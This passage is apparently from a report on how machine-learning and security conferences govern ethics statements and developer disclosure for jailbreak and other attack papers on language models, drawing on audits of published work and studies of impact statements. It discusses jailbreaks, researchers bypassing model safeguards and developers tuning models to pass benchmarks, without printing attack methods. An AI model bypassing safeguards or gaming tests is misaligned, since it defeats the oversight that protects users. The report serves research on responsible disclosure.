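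On the 2026 review form, ordinary reviewers can give a paper the lowest score for "unaddressed ethical considerations", and they can give it one of the top two scores only if it has none. A reviewer who thinks a jailbreak team should have warned the developer can therefore lower the paper's score without involving an ethics reviewer.

The NeurIPS review schedule gives authors who haven't yet warned a developer some time to do so. In 2026, authors received their reviews on July 22 and decisions on September 24. A team that warned a developer on the day it got its reviews would have given 64 days' notice before the decision. That is within the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend, but it only helps if the team hasn't already posted a preprint, as NeurIPS allows.

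### How reliably reviewers notice a problem

The 2021 organizers could check how consistently reviewers flagged papers for ethics review because, as part of a larger experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was about 13%. Some flags were mistakes, raised for poor presentation or plagiarism, which were outside the scope of ethics review. Even so, a jailbreak paper whose team hadn't told the developer might easily have passed review without anyone asking about it.

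Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two of them read the same paper, only one found an ethical issue about 26% of the time, and neither did about 35% of the time. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias but only 34 in privacy and security, although reviewers flagged more papers for privacy and security than for discrimination and bias.

Bengio and colleagues recommended searching submissions automatically for common problems. Late in the 2021 review, the chairs had found overlooked papers by searching for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on generating faces or voices. The same method should work well for attack papers, because papers that present a jailbreak nearly always use the word. Conferences could send all such papers to someone with security experience, without waiting for a flag.

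NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for papers about datasets and evaluations, with a stricter test for flagging papers for ethics review. Reviewers should flag a paper only if it raises an ethical issue that they don't feel confident enough to judge or suggest a solution for. This spares ethics reviewers the easy cases, but it depends on reviewers recognizing what they don't know. A reviewer who wrongly believes that an old jailbreak prompt no longer works would see no reason to ask for help.

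### When the developer has no disclosure procedure

Under the NeurIPS code, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". NeurIPS does not explain what authors should do if the owner has no such procedure. This is common, since many AI companies have no reporting channel or have one that excludes jailbreaks.

Read literally, the rule does not require a researcher in that position to do anything. But under the code, researchers should also take "concrete steps" against security risks that their work could create, and it would be odd if a developer could remove that duty by not setting up an email address. It would be sensible to make a best-effort attempt to contact the developer, as Lent and colleagues recommend, and then report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if nobody replies.

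The rule can cause the opposite problem when the owner's procedure is very restrictive. If authors always had to follow that procedure, a developer with terms like those of the weapons-related bounty programs could block a NeurIPS paper by never consenting. The conference probably did not intend this, but the code sets no time limit after which authors may publish without consent. USENIX avoids both problems because it requires prompt reporting regardless of the developer's policy.

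NeurIPS went further in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* and expected a paper with a new adversarial attack to offer "defenses and other mitigation strategies". For a jailbreak, this could mean testing a filter against the new method, which would help small companies that have nobody to build a filter. However, an author can find a serious weakness without knowing how to fix it, and suppressing the finding for that reason would be a mistake. Warning the developer early is also a mitigation, so authors without a defense can still meet the expectation.

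Another provision of the NeurIPS code bans circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which seems to prohibit a good deal of attack research. A published prompt for writing fraud messages, for example, could facilitate fraud. The ban can hardly apply to all attack papers, because the same code includes instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. The provision is a stronger objection to printing a working prompt than to describing the weakness it exploits.

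### ICML and ICLR

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires an impact statement. Its 2026 call includes a stock statement that authors may copy word for word in ordinary cases. The statement mentions many possible consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper and ethics reviewers can comment on it, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds.

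ICML's stock sentence for impact statements is not appropriate for a jailbreak paper. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, though they may leave out speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Misuse of a jailbreak is a direct risk because a jailbreak is designed to defeat safeguards. But none of the categories reviewers use to flag papers mentions attacks on models, and ICML has no disclosure rule of its own. It refers readers to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion.

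ICML's new publication policy is a bigger danger for attack papers than its weak impact statement. For each paper accepted in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission, including any supplementary code and data, alongside the final version. If a team includes a working prompt for the reviewers and an ethics reviewer persuades it to take the prompt out, the prompt will still be online in the original submission. The instructions contain no exception for dangerous material, so authors should leave it out from the start or ask the chairs before submitting.

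The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to acknowledge its code of ethics. In its 2027 guidelines, it recommends but does not require an ethics statement for papers that raise ethical questions, and lists "potentially harmful insights" among the possible topics. ICLR does require a statement on the authors' use of AI tools.

Under its code, ICLR expects researchers to disclose a system's potential problems to "the appropriate parties, including any party that may deploy the system". This is better than the NeurIPS rule in one respect, because it applies whether or not the developer has a procedure. It also covers companies that host open-weight models for others. However, the code sets no timing for disclosure, and telling every business that uses a model about a problem before the developer has fixed it would make a leak much more likely. ICLR planned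 to review the code every year at first, but it lists the last review as August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Authors also can't take a paper back once they have submitted it to ICLR, because withdrawn papers stay online with their authors' names. The submission deadline for the 2027 conference was September 16, 2026, and decisions are due on December 9, after which ICLR will release all submissions, including rejected ones. A developer that heard about a jailbreak on the day of the deadline would have at most 84 days before the paper became public, slightly less than Project Zero's 90.

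Code uploaded with an ICLR submission becomes public, but authors can instead post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see. A jailbreak team could let reviewers test a prompt this way without making it public.

New conference rules don't necessarily fill these gaps. ECML PKDD, another machine-learning conference, drafted its code, *Ethics* (2026), in February 2026 and borrowed heavily from ICLR's. The code tells researchers to minimize threats to safety and security but omits ICLR's sentence about informing the appropriate parties.

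### Language-technology conferences and SaTML

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several conferences on language technology, which share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors fill in a checklist when they submit, and ACL Rolling Review expects papers to discuss the limitations of the work and its possible effects on society.

Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers at the conference have included the completed Responsible NLP Checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). The announcement lists areas such as datasets, training, computing costs and potential impacts, but not telling a developer about a flaw. Publishing the answers is still useful for attack papers, because a developer or a rival team can now challenge a misleading answer.

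ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* let reviewers and the action editors who supervise them flag a paper for ethics review, but require them to give a reason. Ethics chairs assess the flagged paper before assigning it for full review. This should filter out many mistaken flags of the kind NeurIPS received in 2021. The 2025 plan in ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* left little time, with 48 hours to sort flagged papers and recommendations due to program chairs at least 48 hours before authors heard the decision.

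ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition protects authors from reviewers with unusual personal standards. But for jailbreaks, it has the same weakness as relying on precedent, because the field may already treat printing a working prompt as normal.

The ACL Ethics Committee still wants ordinary reviewers to be able to reject papers on ethical grounds. The program chairs of NAACL, an ACL conference, came to doubt that a program committee should be responsible for ethics review. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they reported accepting six papers that had met ethical conditions and rejecting one. They found the process valuable but very hard to carry out well, and wanted as much of it as possible to happen before submission. They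 also worried about last-minute decisions, which are a more serious problem for attack papers because a developer also needs time to respond.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is closer to the security conferences, and its 2026 call for papers lists novel attacks on machine learning first among its topics. Its reviewers should therefore be better able than most to judge how easily someone could misuse a jailbreak.

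### The rules side by side

All the conferences in the table want the text at submission.

| Conference | What authors write | Who reads it | Must they tell the developer? | May they withhold artifacts? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Optional ethics appendix; list of private artifacts | Reviewers; ethics committee if flagged | Yes, promptly, unless they can justify a delay | Yes, if attackers could misuse them | Rejection |
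| IEEE S&P, NDSS and CCS (as of 2025) | Evidence that they dealt with ethical concerns, but no required section | Reviewers; ethics committee or, at CCS, track chairs | Depends on the conference's call | Depends on the conference's call | Rejection, or publication with a statement of concern |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist; discussion of possible harms | Reviewers; ethics reviewers if flagged | Yes, by the owner's procedure | Usually, but evaluation tools normally need public code | Rejection, or loss of published status |
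| ICML 2026 | Impact statement, sometimes one stock sentence | Reviewers; ethics reviewers if flagged | No separate rule; refers to the NeurIPS code | Yes, but anything submitted with an accepted paper becomes public | Rejection in extreme cases |
| ICLR 2027 | Acknowledgment of the code; optional statement of up to a page | Reviewers and, later, the public | Yes, the "appropriate parties", but with no procedure | Yes, and reviewers can see them privately | Rejection at any point |
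| ACL conferences | Checklist; discussion of impacts and limitations | Reviewers; ethics reviewers if flagged; the public, if accepted | Not among the announced checklist areas | Checklist covers how authors provide data and other assets | Conditions or rejection |

NeurIPS has stricter rules on artifacts in its datasets and evaluations track than in its main track. If a paper's main contribution is a tool, such as a program that tests models with jailbreaks, reviewers should reject it if the code is missing, unless the authors have a convincing reason for leaving it out. Access to a dataset can be restricted by a check when ethics requires it. The track gives a child-safety dataset without such a check as an example of a paper to flag. A collection of working jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced could need a check for the same reason.

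### What each question reveals about a jailbreak

The team with a universal jailbreak for three hosted models and one open-weight model could write in its impact statement that jailbreaks may help criminals and that studying them should lead to safer AI. Both claims are reasonable, but they would fit almost any jailbreak paper. A reviewer would not learn from them whether the three developers had heard about the attack or whether the prompt was in the appendix.

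A stakeholder analysis would require the team to explain what it did to protect the developers, the companies hosting the open-weight model, the people who read the harmful outputs and the likely victims of fraud. If it had warned only two of the three developers, a reviewer could notice the omission without knowing much about ethics.

People also seem to find immediate risks easier to write about than distant ones. Prunkl and colleagues cite an experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had worked with specialists from other fields. The experiment involved one grant program in a different science, but AI researchers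 who have never studied fraud or terrorism are probably no better prepared.

The broader question is more useful when there is nobody obvious to warn. A team that develops an attack on a small research model no company uses has no developer to contact and no customers to protect, so it may list almost no stakeholders. If asked about future consequences, the team would have to consider whether the method will work on larger models.

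It can also reveal harm that many papers contribute to. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines acknowledge that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to hold any one paper responsible. If 20 teams successively cut the cost of automated jailbreaking by 10% each, the cost falls by almost 90%, even though each team's contribution is small.

The NeurIPS code also prompts authors to consider discrimination and surveillance, which a security researcher might overlook. A jailbreak may work much better in some languages than in others, leaving people who live where those languages are spoken more exposed to scams. A paper might also recommend that developers stop jailbreaks by monitoring every conversation, which would somewhat reduce the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong.

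The stakeholder analysis is a better starting point for a jailbreak paper than the impact statement. USENIX counts society at large as a stakeholder, so the analysis can include distant effects. But an impact statement, even a thoughtful one, can omit the developer. Machine-learning conferences could fix most of this problem by asking on their forms which developers' models the attack works on, when the authors told each developer, and which artifacts they are withholding. Authors could answer in a few lines, and reviewers could check the answers without ethics training.

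## What published attack papers say about ethics and disclosure

Before 2025, none of the four leading security conferences required authors to write about ethics, and authors elsewhere could often leave it out. Three groups of researchers have read published papers to see what authors chose to include.

| | Lent and colleagues | *Recognition Without Mitigation* | Sri Ramulu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
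| Papers | 80 on the security of language technology | 54 on AI agents that break into computers | 1,154 on all areas of computer security |
| Years | 2019–2024 | 2023–2026 | 2024 |
| Discuss ethics | 49% | 68% | 27% |
| Mention disclosing a flaw | None | One, about ordinary software flaws | 257 |
| Name the Menlo Report | Not counted | Not counted | 36 |

### Language-security papers

Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of 80 peer-reviewed attack papers from an archive of language-technology research. They also found no statement in any of the 80 that the authors had told a developer. The papers covered backdoors, adversarial attacks (which change a text slightly so that a model misreads it) and data reconstruction (which recovers private text from the numbers a model stores). The team counted any relevant passage as a discussion of ethics, even if the paper had no section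 on the subject. To find disclosures, they read the sections where authors would normally mention one, then searched for words such as "contact" and "company".

Several facts make the second result less damning. The search terms did not include "jailbreak". Thirty of the papers only proposed defenses, so they usually had no new attack to report. Some teams attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had no outside developer to notify. Others attacked BERT or RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released in 2018 and 2019. Lent and colleagues count these as candidates for disclosure because people still use them, but neither company could have repaired the copies already downloaded.

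The age and type of the models can't explain every omission, though. Some papers on OpenAI's hosted models, which the company could have changed, also don't mention whether anyone told OpenAI. The number of such papers is unclear because the chart of attacked models groups OpenAI's hosted models with GPT-2, which anyone can download.

Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code because the link was missing or broken, or led to an empty folder. In the data they published on each paper, 32 of the 44 papers that only presented an attack (73%) had usable code, compared with 15 of the 30 that only presented a defense (50%), so attackers could get working tools from this literature more often than defenders could.

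Attack papers that discussed ethics were more likely to have usable code. Of the 23 that did, 21 had usable code, compared with 11 of the 21 that did not discuss ethics. Perhaps conscientious authors both write about ethics and share their work, which was fairly safe when the target was an old research model. An ethics section is therefore poor evidence that the authors withheld anything.

### Papers on hacking agents

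In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited papers, collected in June 2026, about systems in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. These systems attack computers rather than models, but some authors first had to get past a model's refusals. One researcher coded each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules. Two AI models also coded the papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

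Twenty papers had a separate ethics section and another 17 discussed ethics elsewhere. What the authors wrote was often one-sided:

- Every paper named someone who would benefit, but only 56% named two or more stakeholders, and 31% counted attackers among the people affected.
- In 57%, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the system.
- In 44%, they discussed both harms and benefits. Only four papers explicitly weighed the two and explained the decision to go ahead.
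- In 91%, they described precautions for the experiment, such as isolating it from other computers. Only 15% reported a concrete measure to protect everyone else, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

Happe and Cito identified nine papers that might have benefited from an ethics review but mentioned none. In four of them, the researchers had contacted only a system set up for such tests, and the concern was that an agent with internet access might accidentally hit another system. Another paper reported an ethics screening that had found no need for IRB involvement, and Happe and Cito agreed.

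Twenty-one papers released their code, and six more printed attack prompts without releasing code. Only four papers gave security as a reason for withholding code or restricting access to it. The remaining 23 did not mention whether the system was available. As with the language-security papers, those that acknowledged possible misuse were no more likely to withhold material. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 44% of the rest.

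In nine papers in the audit, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider. Researchers on three papers did contact a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen, but they did not report a bypass. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see the bypass as a by-product of building the tool rather than a finding. The habit goes back to the field's first papers, so developers may already have known some of the tricks. But a researcher who never reports a bypass can't know whether the developer knows about it.

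Most of these papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the audit mainly records what authors did when nobody required more. The sample is small, and none of the papers is mainly about a jailbreak.

### The leading security conferences in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read every paper from USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS in 2024. At least two researchers coded each of the first 460 papers. One person coded each remaining paper, and the lead author spot-checked a random tenth of the total.

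Of the papers examined, 839 (73%) had no discussion of ethics. Most of these presented theory, proofs, better system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and they neither reported a specific vulnerability nor studied people. For example, a researcher who proves that an encryption scheme is secure has no vulnerability to disclose. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many authors neglected their duties.

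Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Authors who study people have a review board to satisfy and a standard list of things to mention, such as consent and confidentiality. A team that tests a chatbot with its own prompts usually has neither, and its paper is counted among those without human subjects.

The 257 papers that mentioned disclosing a vulnerability are 22% of the total. The published totals don't include the number of papers that contained a flaw somebody needed to hear about, so 22% can't be treated as the share of researchers who met their obligation to disclose. If there were 300 such papers, 86% of them mentioned disclosure, compared with 32% if there were 800.

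Many researchers evidently use ideas similar to those in the Menlo Report without citing it. Only 36 papers named the report, but the team found reasoning that matched its principles in 251. The most common kind, weighing harms against benefits, appeared in 159 papers.

A second study roughly supports the main result, that a large majority of papers did not discuss ethics. Hantke and colleagues searched for keywords and found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of the 2024 papers from the same four conferences, compared with the 27% that Sri Ramulu and colleagues found by reading.

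### Jailbreak papers and the files that go with them

There seems to be no comparable audit of jailbreak papers alone. The nearest is *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 31 language-model safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024, 12 of them on jailbreaks. It compared them with 382 other papers on the same safety topics, including 246 on jailbreaks. The study focused mainly on code quality and did not count disclosures to developers.

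They found public code for 44% of the comparison papers and 87% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmark papers discussed ethics, but only 6% of the benchmarks had guidance on responsible use in their code and data repositories. For one widely cited jailbreak benchmark, the researchers had posted 1,803 replies from jailbroken models without any such guidance.

Posting those replies without checking who downloads them is more serious than omitting a warning label, which would not stop anyone from copying them. The difference between the paper and the folder also matters because conference reviewers and auditors mostly read the paper and may think the team handled dangerous material carefully.

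Few researchers seem to mind that ethics guidance is missing. Chu and colleagues asked 42 people what a benchmark's folder should ideally contain. All 42 wanted instructions for installing the software and using the data, and six also wanted something on ethics or responsible use.

### What recent ethics statements contain

Some disclosure statements from late 2025 and 2026 record who was told and when, while others don't mention developers at all. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which describes an attack on the privacy of chatbot conversations, has one of the fullest. The team notified 28 providers in June 2025, demonstrated the attack to those who asked and waited until November to publish. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft fixed the problem in the meantime. Other providers declined to, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

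*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the Menlo Report and describes attempts, with mixed success, to warn the developers of the commercial models it jailbroke. OpenAI's support staff thanked the researchers and passed the findings on. For Google, the researchers used the reporting function inside Gemini, twice on the same day in May 2026. They also wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers. These details show how uncertain it was that the right people had seen the reports, which a bare statement that the researchers had "notified the developers" would have hidden.

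Researchers sometimes notify developers of an attack and still share it. For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, the researchers told four developers before submitting the paper, but they also offer other researchers a database of attack features and prompt templates. The paper's ethics statement says the university's review office advised that the study did not need IRB approval, but that advice has no bearing on whether the templates were safe to share.

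The wording of a statement can also mislead. *ADVERSA* cites a "responsible disclosure policy" as its reason for withholding attack prompts, although that term normally refers to telling the developer about a vulnerability.

Some papers have little to disclose. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested existing jailbreaks on three small open-weight models and published only aggregate results. Its ethics section deals with how people might misread the scores and with protecting anyone who later labels harmful replies. It does not mention notifying developers, which seems reasonable for a study of how to measure known attacks.

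A policy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the public, developers and auditors different levels of access. The public should not get prompts, templates or attack code. Developers should learn what kind of failure occurred but not see the test prompts, because they could otherwise tune a model to pass the test without making it safer. Authorized auditors can examine everything under controlled conditions. However, a developer that can't repeat an attack will struggle to confirm that it has fixed the problem. The testers could solve this by sending the developer a few new prompts that use the same method but are not in the test.

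### Reading silence as evidence

A team may warn a developer but leave this out of its paper, perhaps because it ran short of space or signed one of the broad confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize. An auditor who reads only the paper can't tell whether the team warned the developer.

A reader can also infer a disclosure that a paper doesn't describe. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recorded mentions of "responsible disclosure", and someone using the same method on *ADVERSA* could easily mistake its policy of withholding prompts for a report to the developers. Even an accurate statement that an attack was disclosed may refer to a message sent only through a feedback form.

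Silence across many papers is better evidence than silence in one. Consider the nine papers on hacking agents whose authors bypassed a model's safeguards. Let *d* be the probability that a team told the provider, and *r* the probability that a team which did so mentioned it in the paper. If the teams acted independently, the chance of finding no mention in any of the nine papers is

(1 − *d* × *r*)⁹.

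Suppose that half of the teams that tell the provider about an attack mention having done so (*r* = 0.5). The chance of finding no mention from any of the nine teams would be only 0.2% if all of them had told the provider, and about 8% if each had a 50% chance of telling the provider. Finding no mention would then be good evidence that most of the nine teams told nobody. But if only one in ten disclosing teams mentioned it, there would be a 39% chance of finding no mention even if all nine had told the provider.

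The true value of *r* is unknown, but it is probably not that low. Authors have a good reason to mention a disclosure, since it makes them look responsible to reviewers, and the one team in the audit that found new software flaws said it had disclosed them. But researchers copy each other's conventions, so if nobody in a field writes about reporting bypasses, a team that reported one may not think to mention it. The same reasoning is harder to apply to the 80 language-security papers, because it is unclear how many of those teams had anything to disclose.

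All three audits also leave out work that researchers abandoned or decided not to publish for ethical reasons, so the most cautious teams may be missing from the counts. Papers that conferences rejected on ethical grounds are missing too, unless they later appeared somewhere the auditors looked.

An auditor could send nine emails to the authors to ask whether anyone told the providers about the bypassed safeguards, although people who hadn't may be less inclined to answer. For future papers, researchers could keep the kind of record that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends, with test results and timestamps stored securely for trusted reviewers to inspect. If they also stored their messages to developers there, a reviewer could check who had heard about a jailbreak, and when, without the paper having to reveal it.

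## Whether required statements change what researchers do

A conference can make a jailbreak team write about ethics, but the team may still not warn the developer or remove the working prompt from its paper. A requirement could lead authors to write a statement, think harder about whom their work could harm, or change the study or what they release, and it could reduce the harm that people suffer. Most of the research is about the statements, because they are the easiest to count. A few studies examine whether authors thought harder or changed their research, but nobody appears to have measured whether a required statement reduced harm.

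Requiring researchers to write a statement doesn't guarantee that they think about the ethical issues, because they can have a language model write it. A team can also decide to withhold a prompt without writing anything about the decision.

### What authors wrote for NeurIPS in 2020

Most of this research concerns the impact statement that NeurIPS introduced in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted in 2020. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. It came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model.

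About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. NeurIPS allowed this for very theoretical work, so unsurprisingly the rate was 25% for theory papers and only 2% for papers on applications. The overall rate would be 7% if none of the 74 ambiguous statements counted as opting out and 11% if all of them did. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, even though many of their authors could probably have skipped it.

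Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors balanced good effects against bad ones. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive", 3.6 of "negative", 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". The team called this a crude measure, because a statement can describe a benefit, such as that a method could help doctors, without using any of the positive words.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) identified themes in a random sample of 300 statements. The most common was efficiency (30%), which authors often treated as good in itself without explaining who would benefit. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. About 64% mentioned who might feel the effects, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.

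Fewer authors suggested what anyone should do about the risks. About 21% recommended ways to use AI more safely or effectively, and 24% indicated who might be responsible for acting, such as companies, policymakers or other researchers. Some statements listed benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat. One such caveat was that any reinforcement-learning method, including the paper's own, might have military uses. Other authors argued that they had only improved an existing method and so made misuse no more likely. Researchers who publish attacks often make the same argument, and whether it is true depends on how much easier the improvement makes the attack.

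The NeurIPS requirement clearly led authors to write more about society than they otherwise would have. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with influential machine-learning papers, which another team found very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society. But neither study of the statements looked separately at attack papers or could show what authors did differently because of the requirement.

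### How much thought went into the statements

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from outside their team.

More than three-quarters of respondents believed that reviewers had ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. Some valued having to reflect on their work, but others saw the requirement as a burden, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small and open to anyone who saw the link, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

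Two hours may be enough, since a jailbreak team could take ten minutes to list the developers it needs to warn. Timing was a bigger problem, because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced. Authors looked back on their work in the statements, so Nanayakkara and colleagues inferred that most had written them near the end. The 2020 statements could therefore have had little influence on the experiments, although authors could still have changed what they released.

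Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviews with 24 security researchers give a better idea of when researchers think about ethics. Many did so while designing a study, especially if it involved people or attacks on live systems. Some technical researchers considered ethics mainly when they evaluated and presented their results. Several had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to recreate sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do it ethically on a university network, and another had rejected proposals to deceive cybercriminals.

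The researchers made those decisions using their own judgment and conversations with colleagues, before submitting the work to any conference. Interviewees named university review boards as the most common prompt to consider ethics, but rarely said the boards made them think about it deeply. All 24 had agreed to be interviewed about ethics, so they were probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

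Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers between April 2025 and January 2026, after USENIX had made ethics sections mandatory. More than half said such sections helped them reflect on their work. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference and now use that analysis as a starting point for new papers. That researcher's account is some of the most direct evidence that a requirement can affect how a researcher thinks, but it is one person's recollection.

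Other interviewees put in much less effort. Two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or used language models to write their ethics sections. One senior researcher thought such sections would improve as authors got used to the rule and reviewers commented on their drafts. But a former committee chair argued that people who want to act unethically have no reason to stop if conferences never reject anyone for it.

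One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues worried that requiring an ethics section in every paper would turn it into boilerplate. Another pointed out that reviewers can judge only what authors write about ethical issues, not whether they did the research ethically. Language models make this problem worse, because reviewers could once take a careful discussion of harms as a sign that someone had spent time on it, and a model can now write one in seconds. A model can't produce a genuine reply from a developer, which is another reason to ask jailbreak teams whom they told and when.

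### After the separate statement ended

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist after one year because, the organizers said, authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Any discussion of harms then counted toward the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Authors with little to say about harm could use that page for technical results.

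No study appears to have measured whether authors then wrote or thought less about harm. Ashurst and colleagues urged others to keep tracking this but warned that it would be harder because the text was no longer under a single heading. A "yes" on the checklist is easy to count but doesn't show how good the discussion was.

The most informative recent study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), examined whether authors changed their research after a reviewer's ethics flag, once the original reviewers could no longer influence them. It used papers from ICLR, where even rejected submissions and their reviews are public.

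Searching almost 48,000 submissions, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of these to a later public version of the same project. Four researchers then located each reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions:

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
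| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, authors changed nothing or only the wording. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

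Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often responded at length to ethical criticism and sometimes made partial concessions that were missing from the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. A jailbreak team could similarly promise to remove a working prompt, then include it when submitting the paper elsewhere.

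Only three of the 25 researchers contacted agreed to an interview. One, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. Another thought some of the reviewers' concerns were fair but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. That researcher's team cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people to label more data. So even substantial new work after a review may have little to do with the ethical concern.

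The 83% figure doesn't mean that authors ignored 83% of valid criticisms, because some flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS organizers found in 2021, and in six of the 25 cases the authors already followed the practice in question. The study leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have changed their work to satisfy reviewers, and projects that people abandoned because of a flag. It also didn't compare ethical criticism with technical criticism. If authors also ignore most technical objections after a rejection, the problem is with peer review in general.

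These results are still discouraging for anyone who expects a general statement to change research. A flag comes with one person's objection to a particular paper, so it should be harder to ignore than a blank box headed "Broader Impact". However, authors know about a required statement in advance and could plan for it, whereas a flag arrives after most of the work is finished.

Required statements might change attack papers more than the average paper because authors can still make some of the most important changes after the experiments. They can tell a developer by email, and withholding a prompt takes even less effort. But in the ICLR sample, authors changed procedures, which include decisions about release, in 71 papers and methods in 62, so changes that should often have been easier were only slightly more common.

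Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier ethics flags, and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the concern without revealing the earlier review to the other reviewers. This would be particularly useful for attack papers, because an author who had promised to warn a developer would have to say whether they did. Authors could also explain why a flag was mistaken.

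### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) tries to influence research before it starts. It began with a large AI institute at the university, which agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year.

Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain what principles they will follow to reduce those risks and how those principles affect the study's design. Bernstein and colleagues added the part about reducing risks after early applicants named possible problems and then argued that the problems were unlikely.

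The institute first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, including one from outside the proposal's field, read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but in the first year the institute kept the final decision.

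That year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects for a response, and eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their research design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond during the review. The panel had asked only ten seed projects to respond, too few to account for the 58%, so some of the other researchers must also have reported an influence. Apparently, writing the statement or reading the panel's comments had influenced them.

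The sample was small. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which doesn't account for bias in who answered. The share for all 35 projects would be about 38% if the review influenced none of the 12 that didn't reply, and about 72% if it influenced all of them.

Bernstein and colleagues did not measure how the researchers thought about ethics before the review, and they had no comparison group. A few participants had applied partly because of the review, so they may already have been more interested in ethics than most. People may also find it awkward to tell colleagues that a process designed to improve their research made no difference.

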